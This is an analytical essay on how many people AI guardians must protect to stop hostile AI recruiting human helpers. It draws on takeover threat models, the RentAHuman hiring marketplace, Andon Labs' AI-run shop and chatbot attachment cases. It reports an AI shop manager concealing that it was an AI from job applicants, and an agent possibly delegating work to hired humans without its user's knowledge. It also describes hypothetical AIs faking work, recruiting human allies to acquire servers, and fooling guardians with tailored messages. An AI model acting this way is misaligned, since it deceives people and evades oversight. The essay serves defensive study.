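# Unprotected People and Recruitment by Hostile AI: How Much of a Population Must AI Guardians Cover?

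## What would an AI guardian do, and when is a person unprotected?

An AI guardian is an AI system that works for one person and warns of, filters or blocks attempts to manipulate that person. No complete guardian seems to be on sale yet. Phone makers and start-ups sell partial versions, mostly to protect against fraud. Since late 2025 several researchers have sketched fuller ones, partly because AI systems can now write to enormous numbers of people and tailor each message. Most of this work is about what a guardian would do for its owner. But a population is harder to defend than one person, because an attacker who fails with one person can try another.

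Suppose that Marta and Joel, who have never met, get the same message from a friendly stranger. The stranger offers good pay for small local errands and wants a parcel taken across town by Friday. The stranger is an AI system, and the parcel is part of a plan that both of them would refuse to help with if they knew about it. Marta has a guardian, which searches for the sender's business, finds nothing, and adds a note above the message saying that the sender is probably hiding the purpose of the errand. She deletes the message. Joel has no guardian. He likes the pay and accepts, so the parcel is delivered even though Marta's guardian worked as intended.

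The sender is a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers and the public would reject and is willing to use people to achieve them. Joel is a helper, meaning a person who does something a hostile AI needs done, whether or not that person knows whom it serves. Recruitment means getting a person to act as a helper, which a hostile AI can do through payment, persuasion, deception, threats or emotional attachment.

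Joel is an unwitting helper, since he thinks he has found a side job. He would be a witting helper if he knew he was serving an AI's hostile aim and went along anyway, for the money or out of conviction or fondness. Guardians suit unwitting helpers much better than witting ones, because a second opinion can correct an unwitting helper's false belief. A witting helper may have no false belief to correct, and can turn the guardian off.

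Coverage, written c, is the share of reachable people who have a working guardian and use it. The coverage gap is everyone an attacker can reach who has no working guardian. The conditions "reachable", "working" and "use" each exclude many people.

### From screening to reporting

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes an AI guardian that would screen every incoming message before its owner reads it. The essay describes a great-aunt who deliberately kept her voicemail full because she no longer trusted herself to deal with phone scams, so her daughter screened everything for her. The guardian would do roughly what the daughter did, but for people who still think they don't need such help. It would also look for campaigns in which many fake sources back one another up, which someone reading one message at a time has little chance of noticing.

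Next the guardian has to predict what a message is meant to make its reader do. Lists of known bad links don't help against a polite stranger who sends no link. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* that Google's new enhanced protection for its Messages app makes a narrow version of this prediction, using AI models to read the context of a conversation with an unknown sender and try to identify a scammer's intent. The guardian imagined in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on tools for better decisions, would also watch for signs that its owner is tired, hurried or upset, since the same offer is more dangerous to someone in that state. A guardian can also check facts outside the conversation. The test assistant in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) has instructions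 to verify suspicious requests through independent channels, and tools to search the web or call the owner's contacts.

The guardian then chooses how strongly to warn the person. Forethought describes four levels: no warning, a faint visual cue, a gentle question, or an explicit warning with the analysis attached. There is some evidence that warnings work. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tested a second AI that followed a user's conversation with a possibly manipulative one and gave the user advice, which the user was free to ignore. This was effective in simulations and with real users, but the paper does not establish why. The effect might come from the warden's presence, the fact of an alert, or the content of the advice, and the simulations point to the content. The cause matters because people would use a guardian for years, and an effect that came from its presence or its alerts could fade as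 they got used to them.

Blocking is the stronger step, and it works best where there is a plain fact to check. Android now checks with a participating bank's app whether the bank placed an incoming call, and if a caller who claims to be the bank fails the check, the phone hangs up and tells the user. A guardian has no similar way to check a friendly stranger who asks someone to run an errand, and if it blocked such strangers on suspicion, its owner would lose real jobs and perhaps real friends. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a compromise for a related problem, consent to data collection: the agent handles routine decisions, passes uncertain or risky ones to the user, and lets the user override it. This is sensible for cookies, but in recruitment it would return the hardest cases to the person the attacker is trying to recruit.

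Last, a guardian can report to others. Forethought includes an optional flag to a trusted outsider, and a Montréal start-up already sells a similar tool, an app that alerts an older person's family during a scam call, according to Nichols (2026), in *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time*. The company keeps no data about a call once it ends, which protects privacy but leaves nothing to pass on to the next person on the caller's list. Joel would get no help from a report that went only to Marta's family.

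All five functions share a gap. Nearly all of this technology looks for harm to the owner, and a recruitment offer may do the owner no harm, as when Joel gets his money. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, written after a 2025 workshop at Stanford, gives the example of a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher. A loyal agent picks the one that suits him, whatever commission another maker would pay. By that standard, if Joel had asked a loyal agent to find him extra income, it might well have recommended the errands. Forethought concedes that people can make decisions they fully endorse and that are bad for the world. Gwern goes further and holds that the user's ethics are none of the guardian developer's business. A guardian against recruitment would have to look for harm done *through* its owner as well as to its owner, which makes it a different product from a scam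 filter and harder to justify to the customer.

### Who would be served first

Alex "Sandy" Pentland of MIT has made the best-known case for an AI that each person owns. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025) reports his talk at EmTechMIT, a technology conference. He described a "loyal agent" that could live on a phone or laptop, use its owner's data without sharing it, and have a legal duty to act in the owner's interest, as a doctor does for a patient. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing nonprofit, is a partner in the work, and its subscribers were to be the first volunteers, in early 2026. People who pay for product reviews are probably not the easiest to fool. Pentland seems aware of this, since his measures of success included whether people avoid scams and whether the benefits reach all groups equally.

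He also compared loyal agents to seat belts, which were optional until people noticed that going without them killed people. The comparison is fair as a forecast of how adoption might go, but a guardian's protection can depend on whether other people have guardians too. A seat belt protects its wearer even if nobody else on the road wears one, whereas Marta's guardian could not stop the parcel while Joel had no guardian.

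Gwern's essay, revised in June 2026, proposes a "guardian angel" trained on everything its owner has written, so that it imitates the owner's values and judgment and can both screen for the owner and act on their behalf. A start-up would sell it first to "power-users and knowledge workers such as CEOs or researchers", and later bring refined, cheaper versions to everyone else. Gwern thinks designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, because a guardian is too important to skimp on and costs fall every year anyway.

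Everyone else would have to wait for the price to fall. Gwern cites an estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient per year in 2024 and 2025. If the whole price fell at that rate, today's $1,000-a-month guardian would cost about $37 a month in three years. But attackers' models would improve over the same period, and Gwern relies on regular upgrades to keep pace with them. Attackers could have learned to beat today's version long before it reaches Joel.

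One reasonable argument for this order is that executives and researchers have access worth stealing, so an attacker gains more by fooling one of them. Forethought expects something similar, with early customers in fields such as finance, law and perhaps healthcare, where mistakes have serious consequences. But the argument holds only for attacks that depend on the victim's position. Joel has no such position, and the hostile AI just needed somebody who could carry a box.

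In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that a good assistant needs more intimate data than an email provider or a social network holds, and that no current system comes close to handling such data both accurately and discreetly. He proposes keeping the data in a store separate from the AI and sets six conditions for it. The store should gather a person's data from many sources, work with any AI model the person chooses, prove that its data is accurate, let its owner see and control every use, withstand attack, and be easy to use. The attacks include tampering as well as theft. Tampering is worse for a guardian, because someone who can edit what it knows about its owner could make a stranger look like an old friend. On ease of use, Schneier writes that an assistant "for everybody" can't require security training. Of the six conditions, this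 is the one that bears directly on coverage.

### Five ways to be unprotected

The first way to be unprotected is to have no device or connection that can run a guardian. People who are entirely offline are not counted in calculating c, because an online attacker can't reach them either, at least until it finds a human go-between. The people exposed are those who are partly connected, such as someone with a basic phone, which can receive calls and texts from anyone but can't run a guardian. Older devices may also lack some protections. Android's latest protection for screen-sharing needs version 15 or later, and its defence against hijacked call forwarding is launching first on Google's Pixel phones and a few others.

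Other people have a suitable phone, but no guardian is available in their language at a price they can afford. A guardian has to understand tone and local custom and tell odd requests from normal ones, so a poor translation of an English product would not be good enough.

A third group has a guardian that is switched off. Google's enhanced protection is opt-in, so it is off until the user turns it on. Freiberger observes that new users give up when a tool starts with a long list of set-up questions, and Forethought expects people to tolerate an always-on guardian only once it is reliable enough not to annoy them. This group also includes people whose guardian covers only some of their conversations, because a guardian that reads only text messages can't detect what is said inside a game.

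A person is also unprotected if their guardian warns them and they ignore it. This can happen whenever people are left free to decide, and the designers of wardens and privacy agents are right to want that freedom. If Joel had seen Marta's warning, he might have weighed it against his need to pay rent and taken the job anyway.

The fifth way a person can be unprotected is that their guardian fails, for example by missing the attack, and they may never find out. In the social engineering study, an assistant instructed to protect its owner and verify suspicious requests is the baseline, or "no-defense condition", so good instructions alone do not count as a defence. Many assistants that people take for guardians may have little more than such instructions.

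A guardian can also be persuaded. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that an attacker could shift an AI agent's beliefs by tailoring messages to attitudes the agent had already stated, and that this worked better than ordinary persuasion. It suggests that systems built to mirror their users may be especially vulnerable. Gwern, by contrast, speculates that a guardian that knows exactly whose it is should be harder to hijack, because a command to mail the owner's passwords abroad makes no sense for that owner. The two views are compatible, because a guardian that mirrors Joel might reject every absurd command but accept a flattering message tailored to it, which is the kind a capable recruiter would send. The paper's results come mainly from one open model made by Meta, so we don't know how badly a purpose-built guardian would do.

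Finally, a guardian may serve someone other than its user. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that companies can steer agents to favour the company over the user, and that no rule requires them to disclose this. *Loyal Agents*, the page for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project with Consumer Reports, treats the same risk as central. Consumer Reports wants independent audits, because a promise of loyalty in the terms of service doesn't show how the software behaves.

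People who are unprotected in any of the first three of these five ways count as uncovered. So does anyone who dismisses every warning or whose guardian never works. A single ignored warning or missed attack instead lowers effectiveness, e, which is the share of otherwise successful recruitment attempts that a guardian stops.

Adoption figures tend to overstate coverage because they count devices, downloads or accounts. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 reachable people, guardians come installed on 800 phones, but 200 of the owners never turn theirs on and another 100 dismiss everything it shows them. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 80% adoption, but coverage is only 50%, which leaves an attacker 500 unprotected people to target instead of 200. If e is 0.9, guardians also fail to stop one in ten of the attempts on covered people that would otherwise have succeeded.

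Whether 500 unprotected people are enough for the attacker's plan depends on two numbers. The first is susceptibility, q, the chance that an unprotected person becomes a helper when the attacker approaches. The second is k, the smallest number of helpers with which the plan works, which was at issue in a 2021 exchange between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who both write about AI alignment. Guardians on half the town's phones are a serious obstacle if the plan needs hundreds of helpers from that one town, but if it needs only one, the attacker has 500 people to ask. Does protecting most people help if the attacker needs only a few?

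## How many human helpers would a hostile AI need?

One helper might be enough, according to an early argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) imagines an AI far more intelligent than any person, with no body and only an internet connection. It can plan on its own and buy most of what it needs from ordinary businesses, but it has to find at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into carrying out one physical step. A great many people could do this, because the helper only has to follow instructions, not understand the plan. Once the step is complete, the AI has its own tools and no longer needs people.

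Yudkowsky says this is only the best plan he could think of and a cleverer mind would probably find a better one. This makes his argument hard to refute, since an AI that finds one path blocked can try another. But it also makes his figure of one helper less informative than it seems. One is enough in his example because the AI can do everything else, and a less capable AI would need more people.

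In the same chapter, Yudkowsky sorts safety strategies partly by how many people have to cooperate. A "majoritarian" strategy needs most people, and it works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. If one defector can, everybody has to cooperate, which he thinks is impossible. He compares it to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually comes up. He was writing about the builders of AI, but giving guardians to most of the population is also a majoritarian strategy, and it has the same weakness if one person like Joel is enough for a hostile AI.

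Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs only about as capable as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

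These AIs are vulnerable because people can switch off their servers. To be safe they need property of their own, and Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies to rent servers and acquire buildings for them. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. He thinks a fairly modest amount of such property could house a huge number of AIs. He doesn't say how many allies this would take, but nothing in the scenario requires many.

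Some of these allies would knowingly help the AIs. Besides deception and blackmail, Karnofsky lists genuine promises, in which the AIs say they expect to end up in charge and will then treat their friends better. If the AIs mean to keep such a promise, a guardian can't truthfully warn that it is a lie.

### Errands, names and access

Yudkowsky's helper and Karnofsky's helpers do different jobs, and the number needed depends on the job.

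Joel's job is an errand. The attacker needs one person for each task that software can't do, and almost anyone can do these tasks. If Joel loses interest, the attacker can ask somebody else, perhaps through an online marketplace where people already offer to do small jobs. A plan with twenty errands needs only twenty people, or fewer if some of them do more than one.

Other helpers lend their names, because an AI can't sign a lease or open a bank account as itself. It needs a person who can, or a company with a person behind it. A plan might need only one or two such people, since a single company can rent a great many servers. They are harder to keep than errand-runners, though, because an errand takes an afternoon, while a tenant or company director has to stay in place for months, answering letters from the bank and the tax office. That gives the helper time to grow suspicious and a guardian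 many chances to notice something. Losing this person is also a bigger setback for the attacker, which may lose the property held in their name as well.

The last kind of helper has rare access. Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the chief executives of companies that run large numbers of AIs, whom the AIs might threaten into cooperating. An engineer who can change the settings on an important system would also count. The attacker may need only one person from a short list. Suppose that twelve people can approve a change to a company's servers. The plan's chance of success then depends on whether all twelve have working guardians, and hardly at all on whether coverage in the rest of the country is 95% or much lower. To prevent this kind of recruitment, it makes sense to protect executives and researchers first, as Gwern proposes.

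The number of helpers a hostile AI needs, k, means little without the size of the pool it can recruit from. An AI that needs one helper has k = 1 whether the pool is twelve people or a billion, but defenders could realistically protect everyone only in the smaller pool.

### Does it matter how much influence the helpers have?

Two models describe what a hostile AI gains from winning people over. In the threshold model, its plan works once k people help, no matter how many others refuse. In the share model, each side's influence is proportional to the people and resources it holds, so each person gained or lost changes that influence slightly.

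Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) carefully defends the share model. If unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from ours, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, we might hope that people would decide how at least 99% of the resources in the universe get used. Following the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, Christiano imagines dividing the people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI does, so the 99 groups together should end up with 99%.

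The argument assumes that each group is as effective as the AI, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a group of people of about the same size could do something comparable to whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain power over the distant future, and end up with about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use however they choose. For example, if the AI can invest cleverly, people with good AI advisers can too. The name is a little misleading, because people don't have to copy the AI's strategy as long as an equally good one exists.

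Manipulation could undermine this picture, since some people will be easier to manipulate than others. Christiano discussed this in the 2021 exchange with Wei Dai, which began in the comments on Christiano's story about AI going wrong. He expected people to differ in how careful they were, much as computer systems differ in how secure they are. He thought the most easily manipulated would in some sense "drop out" of influencing the future for a time, but that many would regain influence later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare.

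In the share model, it is a tolerable loss if easily manipulated people drop out of the competition, but the AI gains much more if they hand it their resources. Suppose the AI holds 1 unit of resources and people hold 99, 10 of which belong to people who are easy to manipulate. If those people drop out, the AI holds 1 of the remaining 90 units, so its share rises from 1% to about 1.1%. If they hand their resources to the AI, it holds 11 of 100 units, or 11%. In the comments under his 2019 post, Christiano was particularly concerned about people giving resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time", and less concerned about people who opted out of the competition.

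In the threshold model, a person who drops out loses all influence over the long-run future but could still help a hostile AI, because they can do physical tasks and have an address and perhaps a bank account. Joel had almost no influence to lose, but the attacker wanted only a free afternoon of his time. If a tenth of the people in a town of 1,000 are easy to manipulate, an attacker who needs one helper has 100 candidates.

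Which model fits depends on the plan. A slow contest for money and political support looks like the share model. Sabotage and surprise attacks look like the threshold model, because people can't make up for a disaster by causing an equal one, and they can't launch a secret first strike against an enemy they don't know they have. Seizing a government is also a threshold problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. That is perhaps a couple of thousand soldiers, in countries with populations in the millions. Christiano's argument is about long-run influence, so it offers no reassurance about sabotage, surprise attacks or coups.

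### Wei Dai's doubts about screening

Christiano's hope that only some people would succumb rests partly on AI screening. Dai asked how people could avoid hostile messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted AIs and humans. Christiano replied that he already ignores messages from strangers, and that in the world he imagined, automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. An attacker chooses a message it predicts will work, and an equally capable defender can make the same prediction and raise the alarm. Senders would also have to put down deposits or accept legal liability, so they would be penalised even if the victim discovered the attack only afterwards. Christiano thought that measures like these, along with keeping track of who is worth talking to, mattered more than filtering, which Dai considered most important. He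 compared the problem to cybersecurity and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it didn't seem especially hard in principle.

Dai wasn't persuaded. He imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in his name until Christiano adopted some ideology and began spreading it to his friends. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation about what is right, so Dai asked how a filter could catch any one of them. He considered whether it might learn what the real Wei Dai would say and flag anything that didn't fit. But such a filter would also treat an honest change of mind as a sign of tampering, and people would soon say only what they expected one another's filters to let through.

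Christiano replied that the attack would show up over time. If an attacker always picks the most persuasive of several natural-sounding replies, the defender will notice that the errors keep pushing in the same direction. But he admitted that the defender sees only the reply that was sent, not the ones the attacker considered and rejected. This can matter when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but you and your AI don't.

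Most of this exchange was about moral argument, which Christiano wanted people to put off until the dangerous period was over. (He worried that they would keep arguing online anyway and tell their AIs not to interfere.) But the gap he admitted seems at least as wide for a simple errand. If Joel had a guardian, it could predict as well as the attacker that he would take the job, and it could see that he had a good reason to, which was the money. The job is a mistake only because of what the parcel is for, which the attacker knows and the guardian doesn't. A more intelligent guardian would guess better about the parcel, but it still couldn't see inside. Dai's slow conversation better describes how an AI might win over a witting helper, who acts from conviction.

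Dai had made the related point in 2019, in the comments under Christiano's post, that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit those mistakes. This applies to any guardian that leaves the final decision to its owner, as most proposed guardians do.

### People let you down, and people talk

Recruitment is harder than the threshold model implies. People who promise to help don't always turn up, and some may go to the police. An attacker can recruit spares to cover for those who don't turn up, but each spare is another person who might reveal the plot.

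An example with invented numbers shows how these problems interact. Suppose each recruit has a 50% chance of doing the job and a 5% chance of giving the plan away before it is finished. Suppose also that all these chances are independent and that a plan fails if any of its tasks goes undone.

| Plan | People recruited | Every task gets done | Nobody talks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no spares | 1 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
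| One task, five people on it | 5 | 97% | 77% | 75% |
| Ten tasks, no spares | 10 | 0.1% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| Ten tasks, five people on each | 50 | 73% | 8% | 6% |

Unreliable people therefore only slightly hinder a plan with one task but nearly ruin a plan with ten. Given these numbers, an attacker with a choice of plans would pick one with very few human steps.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets to estimate how often insiders talk: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a scandal over the FBI's forensic evidence. He estimated that, in the best case for secrecy, about four in a million of the people who know a secret expose it each year. Even at that rate, no more than about 2,500 people can know a secret if it is to have a 95% chance of lasting five years,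 and no more than about 125 if it is to have the same chance of lasting a century. Strangers whom an AI recruits online would surely talk more readily than government employees with careers to protect. But an AI's plan might need to stay secret for only a few weeks, so these estimates are much stronger evidence against large, long plots than against small, quick ones.

It is also evidence about people who know the secret, which Joel doesn't. He can tell a friend about his odd new side job, but he can't reveal a plan he has never heard of. If using unwitting helpers cuts the 5% chance of exposure to 0.5%, the fifty-person plan in the table succeeds 57% of the time instead of 6%. The need for secrecy limits the number of witting helpers far more than the number of unwitting ones. Guardians could change that by warning unwitting helpers that an errand looks suspicious, which would give them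 something to report.

Another objection to Karnofsky's scenario is that taking over the world involves a lot of slow work. New equipment needs design, parts, factories and testing. Somebody also has to organise all those AIs, and a manager who suddenly received a million new workers would struggle to find them useful things to do. Rival governments would be watching one another's AI projects closely, and might attack them. All of this would give people time to notice that something was wrong. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people would act on them in time, since people can start fighting quite suddenly in civil wars and revolutions.

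Many of the extra helpers would be people who never joined a plot. Karnofsky mentions unwitting humans who help to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. They would be employees doing ordinary jobs, and people would soon stop using a guardian that warned them against such jobs. Rivalry between governments could even make recruitment unnecessary, if a state built the AIs a well-defended site for its own reasons. The doubts about slow work apply much more to conquest than to a limited act of sabotage, for which one courier might be enough.

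### What if the AI needs nobody?

The opposite objection is that robots and AI workers will soon do whatever helpers would have done. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument about human plotters. Even dictators now depend on other people, because armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. This dependence spreads power, since enough people can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could remove this constraint by replacing these people with systems loyal to a single leader. The few battalions would then need hardly any soldiers. Some of the AI systems might hide their loyalty, and a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised ones.

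If a human plotter could manage with so few people, a hostile AI might too. Karnofsky describes how it could start with no human helpers. AIs already running on a company's servers might fake the signs of useful work while pursuing their own plans. Guardians would not stop that, because the AIs would not need to recruit anyone. Defenders would have to rely on securing and monitoring the AI systems.

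A coup of this kind still involves at least one person, the leader. Someone who replaces a government's staff with AI has to trust that AI completely, since few humans would support the plan or be able to check on the AI. If the AI is serving its own aims, the leader is unwittingly helping it, with access that almost no one else has. The leader's guardian would have to warn against a plan that the leader had thought of and badly wanted to carry out.

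A hostile AI would probably stop needing the three kinds of helper at different times. AI systems gain rare access whenever organisations give them permissions that employees used to hold. To replace people who run errands, robots would have to cope with stairs, locked doors and strangers' houses. However good robots become, an AI will still need a person to lend their name to get a lease, unless the law lets AI systems sign for themselves.

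## Have AI systems already obtained human helpers?

AI systems have already advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and told people what to do. In the best-known cases, the AI had no hostile aim of its own, and a person usually set the goal. These cases therefore show quite a lot about what people will do at the request of an AI or somebody using one, but little about what a hostile AI would want.

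### People for hire

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is an online marketplace where AI agents (AI systems that act for a user with little supervision) can hire people for jobs that require a physical presence. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. A customer posts a job and pays the site, which holds the money until the customer approves the work. Human customers can use a web page, and agents can connect directly through two software channels. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening and was advertising more than 787,000 profiles by December 2026.

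*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had arrived through the software channels. People, rather than AIs, may have decided to post some or all of those 99, because a person can use the same channels by running a script or telling an agent exactly what to post. The number of automated listings could also be higher than 99, since software can operate a web page too.

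Some details are better signs of automation. One account, which used the name "Claude" among others, posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. But a simple script without AI could post just as fast. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their users wanted, and no evidence of agents that an attacker had hijacked.

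Two coders independently read every listing and sorted the suspicious ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | What the poster wanted, for example | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | Accounts opened on other companies' services | 8 | $13 |
| Impersonation | Someone to pose as another person in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance | Photographs of a place, or a phone call to check a fact | 12 | $10 |
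| Social media manipulation | Paid followers and comments | 5 | $1 |
| Getting round login checks | Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 |
| Referral fraud | Sign-ups through a referral link | 5 | $4 |

The paper's price of $25 per worker is the median for all listings, including harmless ones, and listings for four of the six kinds of abuse paid less. The table shows 35 abusive listings, about 12% of the total, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51, or 17%, when they tested screening rules on the same data, and they don't explain the difference. Both figures are lower than the roughly 30% that earlier studies they cite found on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire people. The studies may not have counted the same things, but abuse doesn't look unusually common on a marketplace for AI customers.

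Workers were plentiful, though the paper's application counts conflict. Its text gives 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The lower figure is probably right, since it also fits the rate of applications per view in the same table. The figures for jobs filled are more confused. According to the text, 295 of the 303 listings were filled or partly filled, which can't be true, because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 seems to be the number of workers hired for the 12,049 places available (one listing can offer hundreds). That would be 2.4% of places, but another table in the paper gives 0.8%. Even at 2.4%, there were about a hundred applications for every worker hired.

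Some people may have worked without pay. Of 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers collect the result during the application and then close the listing. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but never received a reply or payment. A single trial doesn't establish how common this is, but the tactic might be useful to an attacker with no money.

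Pérez Colomé's El País article *Hire a human* (2026) reports a later count by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Of 779 listings, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent and 31 by something else. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. YeckehZaare warns that the user or the platform sets the label and nobody can check it from public data. The labels can be very unreliable. Of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings, 300 were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software channels.

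Errors may also occur in the other direction, because some people will enjoy posing as AI employers on a site that promotes the idea of them. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, paid somebody $70 through RentAHuman to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that falsely read "An AI hired me for this job".

It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent or a person is behind a request for human help. An agent called Clawdia advertised for someone to bring a cold can of Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as an agent ordering a physical delivery to a named person "with no apparent human review", and code it as relevant to security. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2026), reproduces more of the advert, in which the agent explains that the man is its own user. Krook treats the listing as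 an example of an agent speaking for a person. It was quite possibly a stunt. Another agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell because "I need a body", which could have been the AI's own idea or somebody's joke.

The listings closest to an AI acting on its own initiative are more mundane. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently an AI coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs, as if it were delegating parts of its own work. Mehta and Deshkumar think an assistant could do this without the programmer knowing.

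El País calls the site's success "symbolic" for now, which fits the tiny share of places filled. Krook adds that the site reveals little about how it operates or is funded, and that some users call it a scam. It may not last as a business, but an attacker who needs one courier needs only one applicant to turn up, and the listings drew a median of 29 applications each.

### An AI as the boss

Much clearer evidence of AIs choosing people comes from experiments by Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. The company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna, which runs on Anthropic's AI, Claude, to open a store and make a profit, and Luna chose most of the methods.

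The trade news site blooloop reports that Luna found painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture, then advertised for shop staff on the jobs site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna made offers after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers this way, and that an agent at an Andon Labs café filled a barista's job without help, from the advert to the offer.

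Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advert "would confuse candidates" and put off good ones. Its aim was ordinary and the deception was mild, but it needed to find people, and it withheld a fact that might have made them refuse, giving a sensible business reason for doing so. A hostile AI would have the same reason to withhold that fact, and it would have more to hide.

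The shop is better known for firing a worker, which TIME reported in August in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The title overstates Claude's role. The AI was largely in charge of hiring, but it mostly went along with what people suggested when it came to the firing. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. Staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Even then, Claude first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

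*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a second, similar experiment at a Stockholm café. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, placed job adverts on LinkedIn, arranged permits and electricity, and sent the human staff instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging app. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and on some days failed to order bread. Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening.

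These agents could recruit people but were poor at managing them over several months. A hostile AI with the same weakness could probably get an errand done but would struggle to keep a long-term helper. This finding applies to these particular models, and newer ones will probably forget less.

In both experiments, a real company also backed the AI. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and is the legal employer of the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay. A hostile AI would have to find somebody willing to do this in their own name. Applicants who looked into the shop would have found a registered business with a human founder, which is a good reason to trust it. The experiments therefore don't show how many people would take a job from an AI that no person or company backed.

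### Attachment and encouragement

Some people do things for an AI because they care about it. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that often talk about spirals, awakening and their own consciousness. Lopez read hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a pattern that spread quickly in the spring of 2025, mainly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user became convinced that the chatbot had woken up and soon began posting on its behalf, arguing for AI rights and sharing prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots.

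These users did unpaid work that helped the character spread, and they knew they were doing it for an AI. They come closest in this section to being witting helpers, although it is far from clear that the AI had an aim. Characters that happen to ask users to share them will become more common than those that don't, even without a plan, much as chain letters do. The chatbot may also have been echoing a user's own mystical interests in a more dramatic form.

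Lopez lists several things that seemed to make people more prone to this: heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or neurodivergence, a past brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. The list is based on impressions from reading posts, with no random sample or comparison group, and it omits people who kept their chatbot's awakening to themselves. Lopez's account is some evidence that attachment can lead people to act on an AI's behalf, but it can't be used to estimate susceptibility, q, because nobody knows how many people met such a character and were unaffected.

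The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was sentenced in England in 2023, involved a far more serious act than posting a prompt. Krook recounts it from the court's remarks. Chail, who was mentally ill, had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika and talked to it at length. In December 2021 he told it that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and when he doubted that he could get into the palace, it told him that he could. Police found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him.

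The judge found that encouragement from the chatbot, Sarai, was part of the reason for Chail's crime. But Chail made the plan himself and wasn't serving any goal of Sarai's, so he wasn't a helper in the sense used here. Sarai seems to have agreed with whatever he said. The case shows that agreement alone, without any attempt to manipulate, can contribute to a violent crime when the user is ill and already intent on it. An AI with the crime as its goal could presumably have done more to bring it about, but it would also have needed to find someone like Chail, and such people are rare.

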